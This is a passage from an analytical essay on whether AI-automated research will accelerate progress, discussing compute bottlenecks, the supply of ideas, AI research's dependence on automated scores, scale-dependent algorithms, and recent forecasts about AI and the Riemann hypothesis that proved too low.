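- **It leaves out computing power.** Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes 5.3 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress is only about 2.5 times as fast.
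- **It treats leaps as separate from other work.** Someone who can test an idea in an hour instead of a month may need less time to find a good one. Bombelli's rules came out of a great deal of ordinary calculation.
- **It assumes that every project needs the same share of leaps.** If leaps are helpful but optional, AI systems could make up for them by finding more improvements of the ordinary kind.
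- **It keeps s fixed.** AI systems may be working through a stock of ideas that people built up over decades. As the stock ran down, s would rise, and an increase from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the speed-up from 5.3 to 2.7.

The most serious possibility for forecasters is that the stock of ideas is shrinking, because a year of fast progress would not rule it out. METR found no visible bottleneck, which is evidence against an imminent shortage, but outsiders cannot examine the analysis behind that finding.

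A modest role for people could also affect a self-sustaining acceleration more than it affects the current pace. In such an acceleration, each improvement to AI speeds up research enough to produce the next one, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an economic model of this by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI does all the research, acceleration sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on TasteVal's trend continuing and applying to research at a far larger scale.

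### What AI research can check

AI systems have made the most progress on problems where a program can score their attempts, and much of AI research consists of such problems. A researcher who changes how a network learns can train it and measure the result. DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve both depended on this kind of score.

The scores are less reliable than a proof checker's verdict. Two training runs with the same settings can give slightly different results, so a small improvement may be due to chance. In TasteVal, the best human experts measured this variation at the start and ignored any smaller gains. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

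Small experiments can also be misleading, because some improvements help only when developers use a great deal of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new network design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A system that ran only small experiments might discard the design, and the large experiment requires 100,000 times as much computation. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also grew with scale. Davidson expects scale dependence to be only a small obstacle to rapid acceleration, because companies probably measure their progress at increasing scales every few months.

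A field can also measure progress with the wrong score. o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability index, even though GPT-4.5 was clearly better by pretraining loss, for years one of the best measures of a language model's quality. An automated researcher that only tried to reduce this loss would have had no reason to develop reasoning models. Cao and Yang's verifier gap can thus occur in AI research even when the new approach needs no ontological leap. In this case the gap closed quickly because researchers already had mathematics and programming tests that showed the improvement.

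Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure how much models depend on a given score. For four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Human researchers do roughly the same when they have no agreed measure of success.

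Other parts of AI research have no comparable test. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a research direction will matter in five years, or whether a highly capable model has the values its developers intended. If automation depends on verifiers, it could speed up work on capabilities much more than work on these questions.

### Forecasts that assumed a barrier

People have often predicted that an achievement would require new ideas, and proving the Riemann hypothesis was among the best-known examples. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and it was still 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that these figures lag behind what forecasters think, because many people do not update their predictions, but even a generous correction would not bring the date close to 2026. Claude did no better, putting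 the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% when someone asked.

A date on a forecasting site does not show why people chose it, and some forecasters may have reasoned only that a problem open since 1859 would stay open a while longer. Number theorists, however, had expected a result like the zero-free strip to need new concepts, and it did not. They misjudged what the problem required, though the proof did not test what AI could invent. The claim that AI progress needs new concepts could be wrong in the same way, because it is also an expert judgement about what an unsolved problem requires.

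Forecasts about AI research have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks a model could complete half of the tasks that take about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting very rapid progress, calculates from METR's assessment that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

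A conceptual barrier could still exist despite these misses, because most of the forecasts did not depend on one. Other famous forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs at the time followed rules that people wrote by hand, and researchers could not extend them nearly as far as he expected. Someone who said in 1965 that AI was missing something important would have been right. But neural networks already existed, and much of what was missing turned out to be computing power, data and better ways to train them.

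Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to Mowshowitz, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. He considers the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, and most of their methods extend recent trends, such as the growth in research taste or in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. Such trends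 would look the same so far whether AI systems were drawing on an almost unlimited supply of useful combinations or using up a limited one.
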